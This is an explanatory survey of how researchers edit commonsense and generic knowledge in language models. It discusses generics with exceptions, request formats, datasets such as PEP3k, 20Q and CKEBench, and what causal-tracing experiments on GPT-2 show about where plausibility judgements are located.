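# Editing commonsense and generic knowledge in language models

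## Generic statements and the usual method of editing a model

A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it picks up a lot of information about the world in the process. Some of that information is wrong, and some goes out of date. Knowledge editing means changing a trained model's output on one chosen matter while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Researchers built the main editing methods for facts about named things, such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. But much of what people know is about classes of things (birds can fly, ducks lay eggs, soil absorbs oil), and many of these generalizations have exceptions. Researchers have since tried to edit generalizations too, and their experiments bear on where in the network a generalization is stored, if it is stored in any one place.

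### Generics and their exceptions

"Birds can fly" is a generic statement, or generic for short. It ascribes a property to a class without a word such as "all" or "most", and it stays true although some birds cannot fly. "All birds can fly" is false because penguins cannot. "Most birds can fly" is true, but it states a proportion, and linguists generally do not count it as a generic, as Allaway, Hwang and colleagues note in *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022). "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" concerns one object, which has no members and therefore no exceptions. Leslie, in *Generics*, describes generics as claims about kinds rather than about particular individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *Generic Generalizations*, distinguishes generics from statements about quantity by noting that "all" or "most" can answer the question "How many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black"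 cannot.

A generic is not just a loose way of saying "most", because people accept some generics that are true of only a minority and reject others that are true of a majority. They accept "ducks lay eggs", although only mature female ducks do, but reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays eggs is female. In the encyclopedia entry's more extreme examples, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred carries it, and reject "humans are right-handed", although over ninety percent of humans are.

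Part of the explanation is that some properties pick out a class and others do not. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, go back to an experiment from 2022 in which Ryu and colleagues asked people for three kinds of rating. Prevalence, $P$, is how likely a duck is to lay eggs, from 0 to 100. Cue validity, $C$, is how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, from −3 to +3. A separate group rated how acceptable the sentence was, $A$, also from −3 to +3. For 64 sentences that ascribe a property to a class, the fitted rule was

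$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P \times C).$$

For a rare property ($P = 10$), the rule gives −1.41, a rejection, if the property is not evidence for or against membership in the class ($C = 0$), and 1.77, an acceptance, if it is highly distinctive ($C = 3$). At a prevalence of 90, the same change in $C$ raises the result only from 1.79 to 2.57, so distinctiveness matters most when the property is rare. Together, $P$ and $C$ account for only 55% of the variation in people's judgements.

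The meaning of generics is still disputed, as Cohen (2022) shows in *Genericity*. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) defends a meaning based on how common a property is within a kind, combined with the listener's expectations about how common it is among other kinds. Its model can then distinguish "robins lay eggs" from "robins are female". Leslie holds that generics express a default way of generalizing that does not rely on counting. Someone editing a model does not have to settle this dispute, but does have to deal with its consequence, which is that the words of a generic do not determine which members of the kind it covers.

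Generics vary widely in how many exceptions they allow. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples ranging from "squares have four sides", which has no exceptions, to "pit bulls attack children", which is true of very few. Generics that hold for only some members of a group are not rare. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) took generics from web pages and Reddit comments, put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each, and checked which word made the property easiest for a language model to predict. With three Mistral models, "all" and "most" each came first in about 40% of cases and "some" in about 18%. The measure reflects a model's expectations, not actual counts, and some results look odd, such as "ocean currents carry water over long distances" being placed under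 "some". Even so, anyone who read every generic as "most" would probably misread a sizeable minority.

An exception is a member or subclass that lacks the property a generic ascribes to its class, as penguins lack flight. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, distinguish exceptions from counter-examples, which show a generalization to be false, and from errors, where the information about the individual is wrong. With an exception, the generalization and the statement about the individual are both correct. A dog is not an exception to "birds fly", because nobody expects the statement to cover dogs. Listing exceptions doesn't eliminate them, because for most everyday generalizations nobody can be sure the list is complete. People instead reason provisionally, concluding that Polly can fly because Polly is a bird, then withdrawing that conclusion if they learn that Polly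 is a penguin. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, cite the human tendency to confuse generics with "all" statements and find signs of it in language models too.

### The wider body of commonsense knowledge

Generics are one part of commonsense knowledge, the everyday knowledge that people assume others have. Another part is knowledge of what could happen, for example that a man can swallow a paintball. The paintball example describes a possible event and is not a generic. The generic "men swallow paintballs" would be false. A third part is knowledge of what people expect of each other, such as that a guest will thank the host.

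This matters because the best-known editing experiments on common sense test possibility. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) had models judge whether short statements were plausible, answering True or False. Some of these statements, such as "soil absorbs oil", read naturally as generics, but others, such as the paintball sentence, do not. A model could judge correctly that a lion may be male without understanding why "lions are male" is a bad generic, so success on plausibility judgements only partly carries over to generics. Larger collections of commonsense knowledge do contain generics, but Allaway and colleagues observe that they rarely mention the exceptions.

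A triple of a subject, a relation or verb, and an object can express either an encyclopedic fact, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris), or a commonsense statement, such as (soil, absorbs, oil).

### The parts of a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In GPT-type models, a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state.

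Two components do the revising in each layer of the stack. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers call it the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the result for token $i$ at layer $l$ as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

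Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ is what the attention layer adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", an MLP layer can add information about the tower at the last token of its name. An attention layer then has to move that information to "of", where the model predicts the next token.

Editing methods treat the MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The picture comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

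$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V.$$

Each row of the matrix $K$ is a key. Multiplying the input $x$ by a key gives a number that is high when the input matches the pattern the key has learned, and the function $f$ typically turns negative numbers into zero. The layer then multiplies each row of $V$, called a value, by the corresponding number and adds up the results. In the paper's illustration, one key responds to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value favours "while" as the next word.

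To test whether real keys work like this, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. Graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the fragments tended to share wording, often the last word; in the upper layers, they tended to share topics, such as television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. Even near the top of the network, a value's top-ranked word was the actual next word of its key's best-matching fragment in only about 3.5% of cases, though this is far above chance. A typical input also activates hundreds of keys in a layer, and for at least about 68% of inputs, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value. These results hardly suggest that a layer "stores" each fact in its own value. *Transformer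 Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer in terms of keys and values.

Meng and colleagues use "key" and "value" somewhat differently, and the later editing literature follows them. They treat the second matrix alone as the store. The key is the whole set of activations that enters that matrix at one token, and the value is the vector that comes out.

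### What an edit does, and how researchers test it

An edit begins with a request, which consists of an input and the output the model should now give for it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of teaching a model that Rishi Sunak is the British Prime Minister (as he was until July 2024). The edit should change the model's answer to "Who is married to the Prime Minister?" but not to "When was Rishi Sunak born?" Training a new model from scratch would also achieve this, but it would be enormously expensive.

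Some editing methods leave the model's weights alone and keep the new information in a separate memory. Methods that rewrite weights must choose where to write, so they bear on the question of where knowledge is stored. Most of them follow ROME, a method developed by Meng and colleagues. They first used causal tracing, which restores single hidden states in a run with a damaged input, and this led them to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They then changed one such layer so that the key for "Space Needle" produces a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". MEMIT, a successor, writes many edits into several layers at once.

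Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state formally what a good edit achieves. If the request is the input $x_e$ with the new answer $y_e$, the edited model should behave as follows:

$$f_{\text{edited}}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope.} \end{cases}$$

Researchers score an edit on three tests. The first, called reliability or efficacy, is whether the model gives the new answer to the exact input in the request. In the commonsense experiments, efficacy is the share of targeted errors that an edit corrects. The second, generalization, is whether the edit carries over to rewordings of that input. The third, locality or specificity, is whether the model's answers on other matters stay the same. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still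 scores its edits on these tests.

An edit that does well on one test can do badly on another. Meng and colleagues wrote false statements into GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. Both methods made the new object more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, so that score alone could not distinguish them. On rewordings, ROME scored 96.4% and fine-tuning 87.9%. On neighbouring subjects, for which the old object was true and should have stayed, ROME kept 75.4% right and fine-tuning only 40.4%, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model.

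Rewording is also a mild form of generalization because the subject's name usually stays the same. When Yao and colleagues replaced the name with an alias or synonym, ROME's edits to GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger open model, held in 44.57% of cases and MEMIT's in 30.98%. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still rates generalization as far from satisfactory, but it also reports that edits made with classic methods generalize unexpectedly in the latest models when people use those models as ordinary chatbots.

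### Why a generic does not fit the standard edit

The standard edit changes the object of a fact and keeps the subject and relation fixed. This suits a fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower, which stands in only one city, so if the answer becomes "Rome", then "Paris" is wrong. Meng and colleagues stated that they had not looked at other kinds of learned belief, such as logical or spatial knowledge.

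A generic usually has many true objects. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, "People eat" can continue with "rice", "meat" or "bread". An apple can be green or red, though not transparent. Making "rice" more probable does not make "bread" false, and the model's most likely continuation reveals little about what it would accept. Gupta and colleagues therefore turned to True or False verdicts. These make the first test workable again, but the edit now changes the model's judgement of a whole statement rather than its recall of an object.

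The class also has many members, so an edit to "birds can fly" should apply to sparrows and owls, and a question about sparrows may not contain the word "bird". ROME writes its change under a key that it computes from the subject's name. Only an experiment can show whether the activations for "sparrows" are close enough to the key for "birds" to trigger the new value. The scores with aliases give little reason for optimism, because most of the edits failed to carry over even though the two names meant the same thing.

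Exceptions make specificity harder to test. An edit to a fact about a named thing should leave the model's answers about all neighbouring subjects unchanged, whereas an edit to a generic should change its answers about some neighbours but not others. If a model wrongly rejects "soil absorbs oil" and an edit corrects it, the model should also accept "dirt absorbs oil", but its answer about rocks should not change. With birds, the distinction is within the class itself, and the triple (birds, can, fly) does not separate sparrows from penguins. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* describes the general problem as one of identifiability, since many different edited models satisfy the same request and the request alone cannot determine which of them is correct on inputs far from it. For example, two edited models can both accept "birds can fly" but give different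 answers about penguins. Which model results depends on the built-in tendencies of the editing algorithm, which researchers do not yet understand well.

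## How a generalization is written as an edit

Before an editing method can use a generic statement such as "birds can fly", someone must write it as a request with a specific input and target output. Researchers use several formats for this, and each keeps a different part of the statement's meaning.

### Why completing a triple fails

In the standard request, the input is an unfinished triple such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the edit makes one object the most probable ending. "People eat" has no single correct ending, and the model's probabilities for all possible endings $o$ must add up to one:

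$$\sum_{o} p(o \mid \text{People eat}) = 1.$$

Raising the probability of one ending lowers the total for the others. Suppose a model gives "rice" a probability of 0.20, "bread" 0.15 and "meat" 0.10, and an edit raises "rice" to 0.90. The other endings together had 0.80 and now have 0.10. If they all shrink in proportion, "bread" falls to about 0.02 and "meat" to about 0.01, although people eat as much bread and meat as before.

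This does not prove that the edited model would deny that people eat bread. The probability of an ending depends on what people write as well as what is true, and people seldom write down the obvious. Porada, Suleman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction*, point out that a text is more likely to mention a person dying than a person breathing. But a test that scores only the top ending would count "bread" as an error. The format is also poorly suited to removing a false object. If a model completes "An apple can be" with "transparent", the standard edit requires a single replacement, even though "green" and "red" are equally good.

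Some facts about named things have the same problem. A person can have several siblings or occupations, and for such relations *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) treats a new fact as an addition to a set:

$$(e, r, \{o_1, \dots, o_n\}) \rightarrow (e, r, \{o_1, \dots, o_n, o^*\}),$$

where $e$ is the subject, $r$ the relation and $o^*$ the new object. Ordinary editing methods do not work on sets. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SetKE*, give the example of the Roman Empire, which extended over both Europe and Asia. The question about its continent is the same for both answers, so an edit that changes Europe to Africa may overwrite Asia too. They compared 500 overlapping triples with 500 ordinary ones from CounterFact, a test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME. ROME and MEMIT did worse on the overlapping triples, and so, on most measures,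 did MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes.

That comparison is not fully direct, because Wei and colleagues count several kinds of overlap. They report that only 315 CounterFact triples share both subject and relation with another triple, so at least 185 of the 500 must overlap in some other way, such as by sharing a relation and an object. Their remedy is to edit the whole set at once, from {Europe, Asia} to {Africa, Asia}, with an algorithm that pairs each target with one of the model's predictions. This works if someone can list the set, which nobody can do for everything that people eat.

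Other researchers avoid the problem. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) keeps relations such as "capital of" and excludes "has child", because several answers could be right. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) switches from completion to judgement for inputs like "Kafka has written", where *The Metamorphosis* and *The Castle* are both correct. Gupta and colleagues made the same switch for common sense. An edit could also keep all the answers by specifying a distribution that records how common each one is. In *ProtoQA*, Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) collected questions that have several answers, such as what people usually do before they leave the house for work.

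### Five formats for "birds can fly"

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* analyses generics of this type into three parts: a restrictor that picks out the domain, a matrix that gives the property, and an unspoken operator, Gen, that connects them. For birds, this gives

$$\mathrm{Gen}\,x\;[x \text{ is a bird}]\;[x \text{ can fly}].$$

Gen makes the sentence a generalization that allows exceptions. Part of the restrictor can also be unstated, as in "ducks lay eggs", which holds only for a subclass of ducks that the sentence does not name. An edit request usually states the class and the property, but it has no slot for Gen.

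| Format | Input | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a statement | "Birds can fly": True or False? | True |
| Free-text continuation | "Birds are capable of" | "flying" |
| Definition of a class | "What is a bird?" | "A feathered animal that can fly" |
| Feature of a class | The features of birds | "Can fly", added to the existing list |
| Class membership | "A mole is a kind of" | "bird" |

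Labeling statements True or False allows for many right answers, because "people eat rice" and "people eat bread" can both be True. But the label doesn't show how many exceptions a generalization allows, so "squares have four sides", "birds fly" and "pit bulls attack children" would all get the same one. Plausibility also doesn't reliably carry over from a class to its subclasses, or from a subclass to broader classes. Porada and colleagues note that it is plausible for a person to give birth but not for a man, and for a baby to fit inside a shoebox but not for a person. "Penguins can fly" therefore needs its own label.

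A free-text continuation can include a qualification, such as "flying, although penguins and ostriches cannot". But other true endings, such as "laying eggs", again compete with the target, and someone has to decide whether the model's output means the same as the target. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, chose multiple-choice tests partly because automatic scores for generated text do not match human judgement perfectly. However, they found that the wording of the prompt and the scoring rule alone could change a model's multiple-choice results by up to 19%, and that on two of their four benchmarks the model often picked the right answer without seeing the question.

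Fixed options can also turn a true answer into an error. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) wrote 900 edits about household objects and tested each with five options, including the old answer and the new one. In one edit, a pillow changes from "soft and warm" to "cold and soothing" because it is in a freezer. The test question, "What are the characteristics of a pillow?", does not mention the freezer, yet "soft and warm" counts as wrong. The frozen pillow is an exception to a generic about pillows, and the edit replaces the generic with the exception. Reddy and Kuo report that a single edit substantially shifted the model's probability from the old answer to the new one, which counts as a success in their setting.

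The edits in the dataset ConceptEdit are definitions, which, unlike generics, don't allow exceptions. If a bird is by definition an animal that can fly, a penguin is not a bird. Adding "usually" to the definition would allow for penguins, but only if the word affects the edited model's output.

Adding a feature works better for classes with many properties, because adding "can fly" to birds does not displace "has feathers" or "lays eggs". Psychologists' feature norms, which list the properties people name for a class, are a natural source of such edits. But a bare list does not show that some properties have more exceptions than others. Penguins, for example, have feathers but cannot fly.

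The benchmark TAXI changes a class membership, leaves the generic unchanged, and tests whether the model applies the generic to the new member. For example, an edit could make moles a kind of bird, and the model could then be asked whether moles can fly. A "no" is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to apply "birds can fly" to moles, or it may have reasonably concluded that moles are flightless birds.

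### PEP3k and physically possible events

Gupta and colleagues took their statements from two existing datasets. Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018) introduced the older one, PEP3k, in *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge* to separate what is possible from what is typical. A man might well swallow a candy, could swallow a paintball and could not swallow a desk. Ordinary text does little to distinguish the paintball from the desk because it doesn't mention a man swallowing either one.

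Wang and colleagues started with 150 verbs and 450 nouns, all highly concrete. Crowd workers combined these into plausible and implausible pairs of subject and verb, or of verb and object, and were told to include atypical pairs and ignore metaphor. The researchers then joined pairs at random into subject-verb-object triples, and five workers judged each triple. The final dataset has 3,062 triples, half plausible and half implausible. All five workers agreed on 90% of them.

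Some of these triples make good generics, such as "chef-bake-cookie" and "bird-construct-nest". *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?* (2019) quotes the second from the dataset. But "dog-close-door" is also plausible, and "dogs close doors" is a poor generic. The dataset includes such triples because Wang and colleagues deliberately collected atypical events that are still possible. The labels often depend on physical attributes such as size, weight and rigidity. When Wang and colleagues gave a classifier information about such attributes, its accuracy rose from 68% to 76%, and size or weight explained 60% of the corrected errors they inspected. An edit that teaches a model that a man cannot hug an ant corrects its judgement about relative size rather than teaching it a generalization about men.

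The False labels are more useful than the True ones for studying generics. If fish cannot throw elephants, the generic "fish throw elephants" is also false, but we can't infer anything about dogs in general from the fact that a dog can close a door.

### 20Q and the loss of "usually"

Porada and colleagues made 20Q from records of a guessing game. One player knows a topic, such as "cat", and the other asks questions such as "Does it lay eggs?" The possible answers are always, usually, sometimes, rarely and never. The researchers kept only questions with a simple subject, verb and object, and replaced "it" with the topic. "Can it fly?" has no object, so this filter would have removed "birds can fly" but could have kept "birds have wings".

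They then relabeled "never" as implausible and the other four answers as plausible. They also removed statements for which only two of three annotators had chosen "never". This left 5,096 statements, half with each label.

The original questions were close to generics, because a question about a cat in this game is normally about cats in general, and the answer roughly indicates how often the property holds. The two-way label removes this frequency information. "Whale-breathe-air" and "wolf-wear-collar" are both labeled plausible in 20Q, but only the first makes a good generic. Restoring the five answers would recover only part of the difference, since frequency alone does not determine which generics people accept.

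The labels don't consistently measure bare possibility either. "Furnishings make noise" is labeled False in 20Q, although a chair can creak, so some players probably answered "never" when they meant "not normally". The dataset contains more usable generics, such as "sunglasses block sun", than PEP3k does, but it doesn't mark them.

### Rewriting and dividing the statements

The bare triples are not natural English, so Gupta and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite them while keeping the order of subject, verb and object. "Man swallow paintball" became "A man swallows a paintball". The new wording can affect whether a statement reads as a generic. Although all three would be labeled True, "A man swallows a paintball" describes one event, "soil absorbs oil" describes soil in general, and "a bird constructs a nest" could be read either way.

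Porada and colleagues had split each dataset into a validation half and a test half. Gupta and colleagues split the validation half again, using about 80% to teach the GPT-2 models the task (base-finetuning) and the rest to choose the settings for their edits. They kept the test half to see whether those settings worked on new statements.

| Dataset | Training set | Edit validation set | Edit set | Sum |
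|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k | 1,225 | 306 | 1,531 | 3,062 |
| 20Q | 2,006 | 507 | 2,548 | 5,061 |

The 20Q figures add up to 35 fewer than the stated total of 5,096, and all 35 are missing from the validation half. Gupta and colleagues also built the PROBE SET from the edit-set statements that both GPT-2 models misjudged, adding paraphrases and related statements.

### CKEBench and "PersonX"

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) introduced CKEBench, which uses free-text continuations. Its 15,600 samples come from ATOMIC, a commonsense database whose entries link two short phrases with a relation. A template puts each of the benchmark's 23 relation types into words. One input is "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to", with the target "live happily ever after". Targets average 16 tokens, much longer than the single names or words in most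 factual edits.

The marriage example is a generalization because "PersonX" stands for anyone, and it has exceptions. But it generalizes over a type of situation rather than ascribing a property to a class with subclasses, such as birds, which include sparrows and penguins. It therefore offers little chance to test whether subclasses inherit a property.

The samples closest to generics use the relations CapableOf, which becomes "is/are capable of", and HasProperty, which becomes "has the property of". It is unclear how many of these CKEBench contains. The paper's appendix lists 512 for CapableOf and 428 for HasProperty, but the sizes in that list add up to more than 77,000, about five times the stated total of 15,600. The appendix also lists 19,441 samples for xAttr, the relation for what an event implies about PersonX, while the main text lists 3,224. The most likely explanation is that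 the appendix counts ATOMIC entries before the researchers filtered them. In that case, CapableOf and HasProperty account for at most 940 samples, or 6% of the total. Adding the relations for location, use, material and desires would raise the maximum to 2,334, or 15%. Over 94% of the entries in the appendix list are inferences about people (what they want, feel, intend or do, and what they are like).

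### No labels for exceptions

None of the three datasets labels exceptions. PEP3k or 20Q may happen to include one statement about a class and another about an unusual member, but neither dataset links the two, so a score cannot show whether an edit to the first wrongly changed the second.

An experiment by Porada and colleagues suggests that exceptions matter little to scores on PEP3k and 20Q. They expected plausibility to rise from "penguin flies" to "bird flies" and then fall at "animal flies". Yet one of their models, ConceptMax, gives every statement the highest score that it or any broader version of it receives, so "penguin flies" can never score lower than "bird flies". ConceptMax was still more likely to rank a plausible statement above an implausible one than the same language model without this rule, with a 67% chance compared with 64% on PEP3k, and 74% compared with 67% on 20Q.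 The datasets may still contain some exceptions, but if there were many, a rule that ignores them should have lowered the scores.

Outside the editing literature, Allaway and colleagues generated about 19,000 examples of specific cases in which some 650 generics hold or fail, roughly 29 per generic. For "birds can fly", the failures include newborn birds as well as penguins. The examples are machine-generated and would need checking, but they could supply what the editing datasets lack, a list of which category members an edit should change the model's answers about and which it should not.

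## Which layers and words a plausibility judgement depends on

After an edit request is written, someone still has to choose where in the network to make the edit. ROME, MEMIT and related methods base this choice on causal tracing, which Gupta and colleagues applied to plausibility judgements in 2023. Their results are the main direct evidence that a commonsense judgement depends on particular layers, but the results have other possible explanations.

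### Causal tracing step by step

Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing for facts. One example prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the correct answer $y$ is "Seattle". The model processes this prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it stands. The researchers record every hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ (for token $i$ and layer $l$) and the probability of the correct answer, $P[y]$.
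2. In the corrupted run, they add heavy random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of the correct answer usually drops. Its new value is $P_*[y]$.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, they add the noise again but overwrite one hidden state with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues normally, and the correct answer now has the probability $P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h_i^{(l)}}[y]$.

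Two differences summarize the result:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[y] - P_*[y], \qquad \mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h_i^{(l)}}[y] - P_*[y].$$

The total effect (TE) is the probability lost to the noise. The indirect effect (IE) is the probability regained by restoring one clean state. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.400. Averaging over many prompts gives the average total effect (ATE) and, for each state, the average indirect effect (AIE).

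Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points (the average total effect). Among the states at the subject's last token, the one at layer 15 of 48 had the strongest effect. Restoring it recovered an average of 8.7 points (the average indirect effect), almost half of the loss. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

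In a plausibility trace, the prompt is a whole statement, such as "Soil absorbs oil", and $y$ is True or False. Gupta and colleagues corrupted the subject, the verb and the object in turn, because the judgement can depend on any of them.

The model's state at "soil" cannot depend on later words, so it cannot contain a judgement of whether "soil absorbs oil" is plausible. At most it contains information about soil that the model uses later. For the same reason, adding noise to the verb in a trace leaves every state at the subject unchanged, so restoring those states cannot have any effect.

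The ATE also has a lower maximum for plausibility (roughly 0.5) than for facts, where it can approach 1. Even if noise removed all information about a statement, the correct answer would still have an average probability of about 0.5 on a balanced set, because the model would give every statement the same verdict.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that causal tracing determines what a model represents almost wholly from how the model uses its states, not from the information they contain. If a state contains information about soil but the model's verdict doesn't depend on it, the state's indirect effect will be close to zero.

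### Severed tracing

An ordinary trace does not show which component is responsible for an effect. A clean state restored at layer 3 passes through all the later attention and MLP layers, and any of them could be what recovers the answer.

Severed tracing separates these contributions. Meng and colleagues first recorded what each MLP layer added at the chosen token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state as before, but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The useful quantity is the difference

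$$\mathrm{AIE}(l) - \mathrm{AIE}_{\text{MLP severed}}(l).$$

The larger the difference, the more the state depended on later MLP layers to restore the answer. Repeating the test with attention layers severed shows how much the recovery depended on attention.

In GPT-2 XL, states in the lowest layers lost their effect on factual answers when the researchers severed the MLP layers, while states in higher layers lost little. Severing attention produced no such transition. This suggests that the important MLP computation happens in the middle layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT. The difference made by severing the MLPs shrank after layer 8, and they took layers 3 to 8 as the critical range for facts.

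### The results for GPT-2 Large and XL

Gupta and colleagues first traced the models before training them on the task. GPT-2 XL judged 51.30% of the PEP3k validation statements correctly and 51.87% of those from 20Q. The two sets contain 306 and 507 statements, so both figures are within one standard error of guessing. The traces were chaotic and not concentrated in any layer.

They then traced the models after base-finetuning them on the True or False task. GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose to 77.12% on PEP3k and 73.96% on 20Q, and clear patterns appeared. As with facts, the last layers had strong effects at the end of the input. Early layers also had strong effects at the corrupted word, which were stronger at its last token than at its first. The severed traces showed a clear gap for MLP layers early in the network. The table gives the layer with the highest AIE for each corrupted word on PEP3k.

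| Model | Last subject token | Last verb token | Last object token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 5 | 5 | 12 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that early MLP layers are especially important for commonsense predictions. They contrast this with encyclopedic facts, for which the strongest MLP effects are in the middle layers.

For the subject in GPT-2 XL, the difference is large (layer 5 compared with layer 15), but for the object it is only three layers. The two experiments also differ in model and task, as well as in the type of knowledge. One used a pretrained model to complete a sentence, and the other used a finetuned model to judge one.

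The number of tokens in the corrupted word or name may also matter. If a word is a single token, as many common nouns are, restoring its vector before the first layer removes all the noise, so the indirect effect equals the total effect. The effect stays high for the next few layers because little of the corruption has spread to other tokens. "The Space Needle" has four tokens in the example from Hase and colleagues, so restoring one of them before the first layer leaves the other three corrupted. Restoring a single state can have a large effect only after attention has combined information from the whole name at the last token. Short words would therefore move the peak towards early layers even if the model stored both kinds of knowledge in the same place. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the peaks are not at the very first layer, but a fair comparison would have to match the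 number of tokens.

The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) traced facts in GPT-2 XL both by adding noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, and by replacing the subject with a similar one, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while the peak with replacement was barely noticeable. Across different settings, the noise peaks were two to five times higher. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by giving the layers inputs unlike any in training. They do not dismiss the results from noise, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. They also note that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. This might explain a small extra peak that Gupta and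 colleagues saw at the start of the object trace.

Replacing the subject would suit generics well. Changing "sparrows can fly" to "penguins can fly" changes the correct verdict, so the trace would show which states carry the difference between an ordinary member and an exception. Adding noise to "sparrows" only shows where the model depends on information about which animal the sentence describes.

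### What base-finetuning may have added

The localized pattern appeared only after Gupta and colleagues had trained the models on the task. GPT-2 may have learned in pretraining that soil absorbs oil, and base-finetuning may only have taught it to express this as "True". Or base-finetuning may itself have created much of the mechanism that distinguishes plausible from implausible statements. In that case, the trace locates a newly trained judgement, and the knowledge from pretraining could be elsewhere or spread across many layers.

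The failed traces of the untrained models don't help to decide between these explanations. A model that guesses gives the correct answer about the same probability with and without noise, so restoring a state can recover almost nothing, as Gupta and colleagues predicted. A flat or chaotic trace is therefore compatible with knowledge in one layer, knowledge in many layers or no knowledge at all.

There is some evidence for the first explanation. The traced statements were not in the training set, and 1,225 training examples are few for learning physical common sense from scratch. But the training and validation statements draw on the same 150 verbs and 450 nouns, so on average each verb appears about eight times in the training set and each noun about five times. A model could learn from these examples that certain nouns are rarely plausible objects, and use this to judge new combinations.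 GPT-2 XL was trained for twenty passes through the training set, which would give it plenty of opportunity to learn this.

A better test would freeze the pretrained weights and train only a small classifier on the final hidden state. If the same layers still stood out in a trace, changes to those layers during finetuning could not explain the pattern. Another control would finetune a model on the same statements with randomly assigned labels, to see whether early peaks also appeared for the statements it had memorized.

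Gupta and colleagues traced only the statements that the model judged correctly, about 236 of the 306 in the PEP3k validation set. This is standard practice, because tracing tries to restore a correct answer, which requires the model to have given one. But the edits target the other 70 or so statements. Using the traces to choose which layers to edit assumes that the model processes the statements it misjudges in the same layers as those it judges correctly. If the model misjudges a statement about soil because it never learned the relevant fact, tracing a correct judgement about sunglasses may not show where to add that fact.

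### Tracing again after the edit

Gupta and colleagues repeated the tracing after correcting the models' errors. They compared two versions of GPT-2 XL on PEP3k, one edited at the last verb token with MEMIT_CSK, their commonsense version of MEMIT, and one corrected by repair-finetuning. For each version, they traced the statements it judged correctly only after the correction.

When the verb was corrupted, the highest AIE at the last verb token was 0.468 in the edited model and 0.200 in the repair-finetuned model. The repair-finetuned model's overall pattern resembled that of the model before any repair. Gupta and colleagues take the edited model's higher AIE as confirmation that localization improves where the edit was made, and as support for the link between tracing and editing.

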